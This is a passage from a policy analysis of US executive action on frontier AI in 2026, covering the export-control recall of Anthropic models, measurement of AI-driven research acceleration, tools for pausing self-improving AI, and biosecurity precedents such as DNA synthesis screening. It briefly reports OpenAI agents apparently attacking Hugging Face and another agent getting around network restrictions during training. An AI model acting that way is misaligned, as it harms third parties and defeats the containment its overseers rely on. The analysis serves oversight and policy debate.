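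No court had publicly ruled by December 2026 on whether the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued it did, but the department lifted the controls a week after the suit began. The act also shields export control decisions from most ordinary court review. Anthropic, the company most affected, negotiated instead of suing. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing only weeks earlier, and a long lawsuit with its flagship models switched off would have deterred investors.

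### OpenAI's staged release

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners. It had shown the government what the model could do and limited the launch at the government's request. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the following weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

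Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls OpenAI's partners "government-approved". OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. Officials who receive a list of names can easily use it to veto partners, but OpenAI did not describe a veto.

OpenAI staged the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No licence requirement for the model is publicly known, so this was formally a voluntary step. But the government was in a much stronger position to ask than it had been a month before, with the public model of OpenAI's closest competitor, Anthropic, in its second week offline. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary pre-release review is after that. CEPA, a think tank, says voluntary frameworks may in practice need coercive tools, though it criticises how the government used export controls in this case. The staged launch was probably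 better for everyone than Anthropic's shutdown, since security teams could start work and no customer lost a product they were already using.

### An emergency power or a recall without rules?

One argument for the government's action is its speed. Even without an AI statute, the executive got a model offline three days after launch. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the reason for hurrying, which is that nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The government also got Anthropic to promise officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, accepts in *The Anthropic episode* that the control may have reflected a legitimate security concern, and he rejects the theory that Washington was aiming a "kill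 switch" at Europe.

Anthropic objected that the response was disproportionate. It argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't trigger the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It did not object to the government having such a power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that on 10 June Amodei had called for compulsory outside testing for four dangers, including biological weapons and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed. But Anthropic wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said that this was not such a process.

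Other critics focus on the use of export controls. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says the directive amounts to the compulsory preclearance that Trump's order had disclaimed ten days earlier, with even less process. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such unpredictable policy does not benefit security. Some observers suspected the administration of acting on a grudge, because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which was consistent with that suspicion.

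The lack of a known standard seems to me the most serious of these complaints. Hoefer describes two tests the government might have used: whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or whether it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's comparison with older models is close to a complete defence under the first test but irrelevant under the second, which would make nearly every frontier model a candidate for control. The AI Diffusion Rule had included a rough version of the first test by exempting closed models weaker than the best published ones. In June 2026 nobody outside the government knew which test applied, so companies couldn't comply in advance.

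The executive can act without a new statute and still make its criteria public. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical thresholds that worry it through a holding category in its control list for items not yet classified. CAISI already tests models, so the government would mostly have to decide which results lead to which restrictions. Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Officials could borrow from the scale, although companies would then have written much of the test for their own products.

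The letter restricted foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Such checks would be hard to build because, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in the National Law Review, they would have to cover every customer's internal tools and automated agents that call the model, as well as people who log in directly. But if developers do build them, a model would keep running for every American under the same letter, including one who wanted to attack a power grid or make a pathogen.

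### What has the government done since?

No second letter of this kind against a model had become public by December 2026. That is weak evidence that none exists, because BIS keeps these letters private and the public learned of this one when Anthropic announced it. In September a transparency group asked a federal court to make BIS and other agencies release records. The motion, Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), concerns the voluntary review framework and the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, not the June letters.

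The major remote-access rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November concerns chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. WilmerHale thinks even this rule appears to expand BIS's authority, since BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. Still, the licence covers hardware that actually leaves the country or changes hands abroad, which gives the government a firmer basis for control than it had with Fable 5.

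The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control on model weights among the provisions removed, effective 19 November. That control was the only entry on the government's control list written for AI models, and the government deleted it without replacing it, five months after stopping a model by calling it a controlled export. To stop another model this way, officials will have to start by sending another letter.

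## Can executive action reach self-improving AI before release?

Anthropic received the June letter after a public launch. By then, officials knew the model existed and outsiders had found a way around its safeguards. With self-improving AI, officials may never have a launch to react to, because a company can train a model, use it to develop the next one and keep both to itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes Anthropic's recent acceleration to unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026.

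The 30-day access period in Trump's June order never starts for such a model, even though the danger may begin inside the company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk that people lose control of AI systems. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that governments may fail to notice new AI abilities that exist only inside a company, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and so lose time to prepare defences.

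### How much AI research does AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure was for August, up from under 1% in February.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task at AL4, where it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. No task reached AL5, but more than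 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI.

This measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and gain little speed if people then had to check everything. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic by June.

Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was lower than many people expected. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August Risk Report that AI assistance had made internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under twofold, which it thought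 was more likely too high than too low, but it also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above twofold.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. OpenAI's intern and Anthropic's 26% can't be compared, because each company measured itself on a scale it chose.

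### The outside estimate

A newer figure comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

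METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers, and expected fully autonomous work to matter more soon.

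The estimate depends a good deal on how it is calculated. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later climb look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check.

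Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a fair reason to withhold them from competitors, but it applies less to a government that can protect secrets.

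If the estimate is right, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, treats a model's overall capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains that researchers find (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). If growth in compute stays the same, those gains must come two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, output rises with the square root of labour, so the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in results, or roughly four to nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates that labour has sped up about ten times.

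Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about twelve, in informal polls, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence, so the match adds little support. The equal weighting is also an assumption. If computing power is the main limit on experiments, even ten times the labour would produce a smaller gain.

Governments could see little of this acceleration without Anthropic's help. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi explains that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the underlying pace hadn't changed, but the unreleased models make that hard to maintain. An official could have learned of the acceleration before METR's report, but mainly from Anthropic, which publishes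 a technical document called a system card with each new model. The card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi, and Infobae reports that the one for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack?

The companies themselves can also be late to learn what their systems have done. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers. METR and another outside group published their findings on 26 August.

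For about a week after the attack, the company running the agents did not know it was responsible. If the law had required a report within, say, 72 hours of discovery, that period would have started on 20 July. IFP also notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose this incident.

The companies themselves decided on the pauses that followed. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on models meant for deployment. It announced this pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September, after another agent had got around network restrictions during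 training, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

These pauses slowed the companies down in a close race, so they are evidence of restraint. They also show that a developer can stop work within days if it wants to. But each company that wanted to resume also judged whether resuming was safe, and outsiders couldn't see most of the evidence it used.

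### What would a government need?

To make that judgment itself, a government would need five things:

- information early enough to act on
- an agreed threshold for action
- staff who can judge the evidence
- power to slow or stop the work
- a rule for when it may resume

Suppose a company's AI agents do most of its research, and its internal pace of progress doubles in three months. The company has not released the model responsible and has no plan to.

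The company could lawfully say nothing. The June framework is voluntary and deals with hacking, and CAISI sees only the unreleased models that developers choose to show it. Export controls would give the government information only if the company needed a licence, which it doesn't for work by American staff on computers in the United States.

The Defense Production Act could work better, because under section 705 officials could demand the company's internal benchmark scores and records of how it uses its agents. But the company could argue that the questions don't serve the Act's purposes, and the section could lapse in December. Officials would also send a demand to one company only if somebody already suspected something. Only a regular reporting requirement, like the quarterly reports the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, would be likely to reveal a doubling that nobody outside the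 company had noticed.

Once officials had the figures, they would have to decide whether they were bad enough to act on. The executive branch has published no threshold for this risk. CAISI could write one as guidance, but the company could ignore it. A Defense Production Act rule could define when a company must report, and an export rule could define which models need a licence, but neither would set the point at which research has become too fast.

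Anthropic's own policy shows that even a numerical threshold leaves room for argument. As Cotra describes it, "dramatic acceleration" means that overall progress is running, or is about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These readers were working from the same policy, and METR had a year of benchmark scores. Our hypothetical company has three months of data, perhaps covering only one or two models, and could honestly say that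 the doubling might be noise.

Officials would therefore need experts, and CAISI is the obvious place to find them. METR's work suggests that a small team can learn a great deal in eleven weeks if the company cooperates. Such a team can also catch weak reasoning. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) accepted the company's finding of very low risk because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests. It concluded that it would probably have disagreed with the finding on the report's evidence alone.

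The company could refuse to let CAISI's staff in. Section 705 lets officials inspect records and take sworn testimony, but lawyers would prepare the witnesses, and the records' usefulness would depend on who read them. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity each week and sends about 50 to human reviewers, according to IT之家. Officials who demanded all the records would have to rely on a similar filter, quite possibly one built by the company under investigation.

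The executive's weakest power is its power to slow the work. Neither the framework nor CAISI has any power to slow it. An allocation order under section 101 of the Defense Production Act might take computing away from the research, but the company could challenge the order as a misuse of a law about scarce supplies. Any developer could decline to join a collective slowdown under section 708 of the same act.

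Export controls could reduce human oversight of this company's research without stopping it. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June could bar the company's foreign researchers from using its models, and many of the people supervising the agents might then have to stop work. The American staff could keep the agents running, since a restriction based on nationality wouldn't apply to software, and the company would still be obeying the letter in full.

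These instruments also lack a rule for ending a pause. The Commerce Department published no conditions for lifting its restrictions on Anthropic before it lifted them in June. CAISI could test whether a company had fixed a particular fault, but it would be harder to decide what would make a doubled pace of research acceptable. The conditions might include better monitoring, more human review of the agents' work, or time for defences to catch up. A company that doesn't know what would end a pause has more reason to fight it in court and less reason to share the evidence that might start one.

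### The Institute for Progress proposals

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. IFP found "pacing" too vague to be a policy and proposed specific steps. Officials would first identify research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from those activities to safety research, protecting society against AI-driven disruption, or bringing existing AI into wider use. IFP doesn't think the present level of automation justifies this yet, but it wants the preparations made now.

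IFP makes 23 recommendations, most addressed to a named institution. Those not about defences against cyber and biological attack divide roughly as follows.

| Aim | What the executive could do alone | What needs Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Direct intelligence agencies to track foreign AI research; keep track of who buys American AI chips | Compulsory risk frameworks, incident reports, published rules for model behaviour and protection for whistleblowers |
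| Expertise | Make CAISI the government's hub for frontier AI by executive order | At least $84 million a year for CAISI |
| Thresholds | Have CAISI write guidelines with risk thresholds, "if-then" commitments and levels of human oversight | Nothing, while the guidelines stay voluntary |
| Verification | Form a consortium with industry; run prize competitions and research programmes | Money beyond existing budgets and donations |
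| American lead | Tighten existing chip controls; write guidelines against theft of model weights | New export-control statutes; laws on electricity supply and data centres |
| International work | Use the dialogue with China and the network of national AI institutes | Nothing for talks and shared guidelines |

The president could therefore start on much of the programme immediately. The CAISI guidelines would fill the most obvious gap in the hypothetical case, since officials and companies would at least have discussed a threshold before anybody crossed it. The president could also give CAISI's director a direct line to a senior White House official, as IFP recommends, though a later president could remove it.

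The verification work addresses a practical objection to slowing down, which is that a cautious company can't tell whether its rivals are slowing too. IFP's ideas include devices that infer what a data centre is doing from its power use, re-running small, randomly chosen pieces of computing, and a trusted AI system that inspects secret records, reports only whether someone has broken an agreement, and then wipes its memory. None is mature, and IFP says barely 50 people in the world work on the problem. IFP expects that American officials could enforce limits at home without such technology by threatening legal action, but that this might put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism for slowing or pausing development.

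The proposals are weaker at compelling companies to act. IFP wants to avoid a new regulatory apparatus that somebody might misuse, and none of its recommendations would let officials halt research. The CAISI guidelines would only prompt a company that crossed a threshold to consider moving resources elsewhere. That might be enough for a company that was already worried, but the one in the hypothetical case could disagree with the guidelines and carry on.

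IFP also opposes requiring companies to publish figures on how much research they delegate to AI, how often people check it and how fast their internal models are improving, although it wants them to do so voluntarily. Legal duties would instead cover risk management and incidents. This is odd, because IFP itself argues that the public interest in company-level figures outweighs commercial sensitivity. AI progress can accelerate without any incident, and companies with unfavourable figures are the least likely to volunteer them.

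Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, welcomed the proposals. In issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2026) compared AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake and hardly any instruments. Most of what IFP would have the executive do alone would add instruments, that is, ways to monitor AI development.

### Is the threshold too uncertain for a binding rule?

Critics of a binding rule can point out that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on which reasonable choices the analyst makes. If a law required research to stop at twice the old pace, whether it applied would depend on who did the calculation. IFP also argues that even full automation might only keep progress on its present trend, because computing for experiments could run short and each new discovery could take more effort than the last. A mistaken halt would delay useful technology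 and use up part of the American lead over China, which IFP puts at about eight months.

This is a strong argument against writing a fixed multiple into a ban, but a much weaker one against a duty to report. If officials set a reporting threshold too low, companies waste some staff time and the government receives figures it didn't need. Officials can also tie the duty to facts that are easier to establish than overall acceleration, such as the benchmark scores of internal models or the share of experiments that AI designs. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, an ability to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Lawyers could dispute what "materially" means, but a company unsure whether its model qualifies could file a report anyway.

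The choice of what triggers a reporting duty still matters. Biden's 2023 duty depended mainly on how much computing a company used to train a model. Such a rule would have covered the largest training runs, but METR found that faster growth in training compute wasn't behind Anthropic's acceleration. A company could double its pace while its compute grew as officials expected. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the recent transparency laws don't focus on indicators of research automation either, so what outsiders know depends on "patchy, voluntary releases".

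Reporting would also create a security risk, because foreign spies would want to steal a government database of the methods that make AI research faster. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap would apply to any leak. Officials could reduce that danger by asking companies for their results but not their methods. They would then know that a company had sped up without fully knowing why. That is roughly what METR's public readers know now, but officials would know it about every large developer, including those that had not chosen to disclose it.

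The figures would also help settle the uncertainty that makes a ban so hard to draft, though perhaps not in time. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* treats the arrival of agents with strong autonomous research skills as the natural deadline for having safeguards ready. Legislators who wait for an undisputed measure of acceleration before requiring anything would probably get one only after that deadline.

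## How well has executive policy governed bioterrorism risk?

No government has regulated self-improving AI for long enough to know whether legislation or executive policy works better, but biosecurity has a longer record. Since 2002 an American statute has controlled who may hold the most dangerous pathogens, while executive policy has governed risky experiments and purchases of synthetic DNA. Both kinds of rule have been through several changes of president, though the comparison is imperfect because a dangerous pathogen is easier to define than a dangerous experiment.

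### The select agent programme

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. In June 2002, Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act. An older law had regulated shipments of dangerous pathogens, and the new one also covered possession. It required the health and agriculture departments to list the "select agents" that pose a severe threat and to review the list at least every two years. The list now has roughly 60 entries, including anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin.

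Any university, company or government laboratory that holds a select agent must register, regardless of who funds its work. The FBI checks the background of each person who will have access. Inspectors can arrive without warning, and officials can suspend a registration. The act set maximum civil fines of $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, and these limits have since risen with inflation. Holding an agent without registering can lead to five years in prison.

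Officials have enforced the select agent rules. In 2007 the CDC ordered Texas A&M University to stop its select agent work after the university failed to report one worker's infection and other exposures. The university later paid $1 million. But registration and inspection don't catch every failure. In 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that an Army laboratory in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax that its staff thought they had killed.

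The programme's main weakness is that it covers only the agents on its list. In 2023 officials in Reedley, California, found an unlicensed private laboratory storing containers labelled with the names of infectious agents. The CDC found no sign of select agents, so the programme didn't apply. The virus that causes Covid-19 isn't on the list either, although the health department added some laboratory-made hybrids of it in 2021. A modified pathogen might not match any entry. The programme also doesn't cover a person who still has only a design and an AI model.

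### Research oversight

American rules on experiments come mostly from the conditions attached to federal research money. Since 2012, successive administrations have issued policies on research that someone could misuse, and on "gain-of-function" work that might make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The Biden administration merged these into one policy in May 2024 and gave institutions until 6 May 2025 to prepare.

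On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the federal framework on DNA screening and 120 days to do the same with the research policy. The office also had 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal money and to propose legislation for any powers the executive lacked. The administration therefore recognised from the start that funding conditions might not be enough.

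The National Institutes of Health released the new research policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months after it was due in early September 2025. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad, and requires a risk assessment and review by an independent body for borderline projects. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes the main change as a move away from lists of agents, so the policy can apply to work on any biological agent if the likely result is dangerous enough. Institutions must assess all their life sciences research and monitor some of the work they do without federal funds. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding for up to five years.

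This fixes the weakness of the select agent list, but is less clear than a list. A scientist can look up a pathogen on a list, but may honestly disagree with a reviewer about whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the policy could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general. Agencies had up to 120 days, until about mid-November, to issue guidance that might resolve some of the uncertainty.

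The policy has few provisions on AI. Wain-Hobson (2026), who supports the policy, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that it allows research done purely on a computer unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern or leads to a biological agent that meets the definition. The White House science office will convene an interagency group to follow developments where AI and biology meet. So the policy could stop a federally funded laboratory from making an AI-designed virus, but generally not from designing one.

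### Synthesis screening

Many laboratories order DNA online from specialist suppliers, which make it to the customer's sequence. In synthesis screening, the supplier compares that sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. A growing number of laboratories also own benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA on site.

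Private companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA before the government asked them to. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and by the middle of the decade companies had screening software for voluntary use. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by government and industry. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance in November 2009 and received 22 responses during a 60-day comment period, according to its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). The final version, issued within a year of the draft, was voluntary, as is the broader version that replaced it in 2023.

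In April 2024 the Biden administration barred researchers from spending federal life sciences funding on synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesis machines unless the supplier followed a new screening framework. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, parts of the framework took effect on 26 April 2025. Trump ordered the framework replaced nine days later.

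The replacement framework was due in early August 2025. Until it arrived, suppliers had a framework that the government had said it would rewrite, and the health department's web page on it, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said it would be updated once there was a new one. The old timetable still applied, and under it a stricter standard was to begin on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would then have to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, eleven days before that date, that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared. The White House replaced the whole framework on 5 November, 15 months after its own deadline.

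### What the November 2026 policy does

The new policy is much stronger than the one it replaced. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. Now NIST will verify the screening software and try to defeat it in tests. Suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, adds that a researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Violators can lose their funding immediately and face liability under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

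*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises reporting in Science, says that Drew Endy, a biological engineer at Stanford, called the move to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed it but warned that a buyer could split orders among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Gronvall pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. For those, it only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, since screening does nothing about pathogens that people obtain or alter in other ways.

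The policy depends heavily on NIST, which has to write standards and test suppliers within months. It makes those duties subject to available funding, and Endy isn't sure the money will come. The rules are due to take full effect in October 2027, almost two and a half years after the order to replace the old framework.

Staff losses may have caused some of the delay. About 30 people worked on biological security at the White House by the end of Biden's term. Trump's administration cut the team when he returned to office, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which relays an August 2026 Washington Post investigation. The administration also closed a National Security Council unit on health security and the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy.

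By August 2026 the administration had begun to rebuild. It had reopened the pandemic office in the spring, after an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Politico reported a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official, and OpenAI was briefing the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. A White House official told the Post that the administration had been developing policy for over a year and was strengthening Biden-era rules that had been too limited. The November policy supports the second claim, but it also means the government spent that year without the stronger rules.

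### A supplier with no federal customers

Suppose a small American company makes DNA for private biotechnology firms and hobbyists. Neither the company nor its customers receive federal funding, and it wants to save money by not screening.

| Regime | Kind of rule | What it requires of this supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent programme | Statute | Registration before it holds a listed agent, or genetic material that the rules treat as one; no general duty to screen |
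| Export controls | Agency rules under a statute | A licence to send certain pathogen genes abroad, so it needs to check foreign orders |
| Health department guidance of 2010 and 2023 | Guidance | Nothing; it recommends screening |
| 2024 framework | Funding condition | Nothing |
| November 2026 policy | Funding condition | Nothing; it encourages screening of all orders |
| Cotton–Klobuchar bill | Proposed statute | Screening of orders and customers, with fines for violations |

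This company therefore has no federal duty to screen domestic orders. Criminal law would still apply if it knowingly helped someone make a weapon, but a supplier that doesn't look at its orders is unlikely to know it is doing so. If it later wants to sell to a federally funded university, it will have to become a certified supplier. Even then, according to NTI, it would not have to screen its private customers' orders.

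Most large suppliers will probably screen every customer, because they already do and because running two systems is inconvenient. The company in the example is more worrying. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away business, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale. The same concern appears in the preamble to the November policy. A funding condition has no effect on a competitor that doesn't want federally funded customers.

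Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American purchasing rules may spread screening abroad, since foreign suppliers want access to American customers. A domestic statute can't easily do that by itself. But the rules would still miss suppliers that don't want to sell to the federally funded part of the market.

### How much does AI help a novice?

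The gap for private customers matters more if AI models give novices real help, because few people could otherwise do anything dangerous with the DNA they buy. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) points out that this result left open whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

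The research group Active Site tested this in a randomised trial in summer 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, they worked on five harmless laboratory tasks that together modelled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

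Active Site's trial, reported in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, found no significant difference between the AI and internet groups on its main outcome, completing all three core tasks. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed them, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. The paper acknowledges that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. The trial makes a large effect unlikely but can't rule out a modest one.

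The separate tasks were more informative because roughly half the participants succeeded at each. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, where values below 1 would mean that AI help made success less likely.

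The result may have been weak partly because the models weren't good enough. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND, which found that the models often gave wrong advice. Many people had expected the main obstacle to be hands-on laboratory skill, which is hard to put into words. If bad advice was also a large obstacle, the result is less reassuring about later models, because developers can reduce errors more easily than they can teach hands-on skill through a chatbot.

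A different study, *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), found that AI models helped novices much more on tasks done entirely at a computer. Novices with access to several models had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems and were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without the models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, they beat experts who had only the internet. The models working alone often did better still, so the novices weren't getting all the help they could have. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

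The two studies are compatible. AI was already very helpful with planning and analysis, while laboratory work remained a serious barrier in mid-2025. Neither shows how high that barrier is for someone with some training, or for someone using the much stronger models released since. Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 report by RAND, a policy research organisation, told Axios that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed".

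In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi proposes deciding in advance what evidence should lead to which action. In 2023 he had to judge whether two cases of bird flu in Cambodia were urgent enough to brief the president. His team had already chosen sustained spread between people as the trigger, and when the data didn't show it, he advised waiting. For AI, he would watch for a novice overcoming experimental problems that used to require an expert, or for an AI-generated sequence of concern appearing in an order to a DNA supplier. The second would usually be noticed only if the supplier was screening orders.

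### The Cotton–Klobuchar bill

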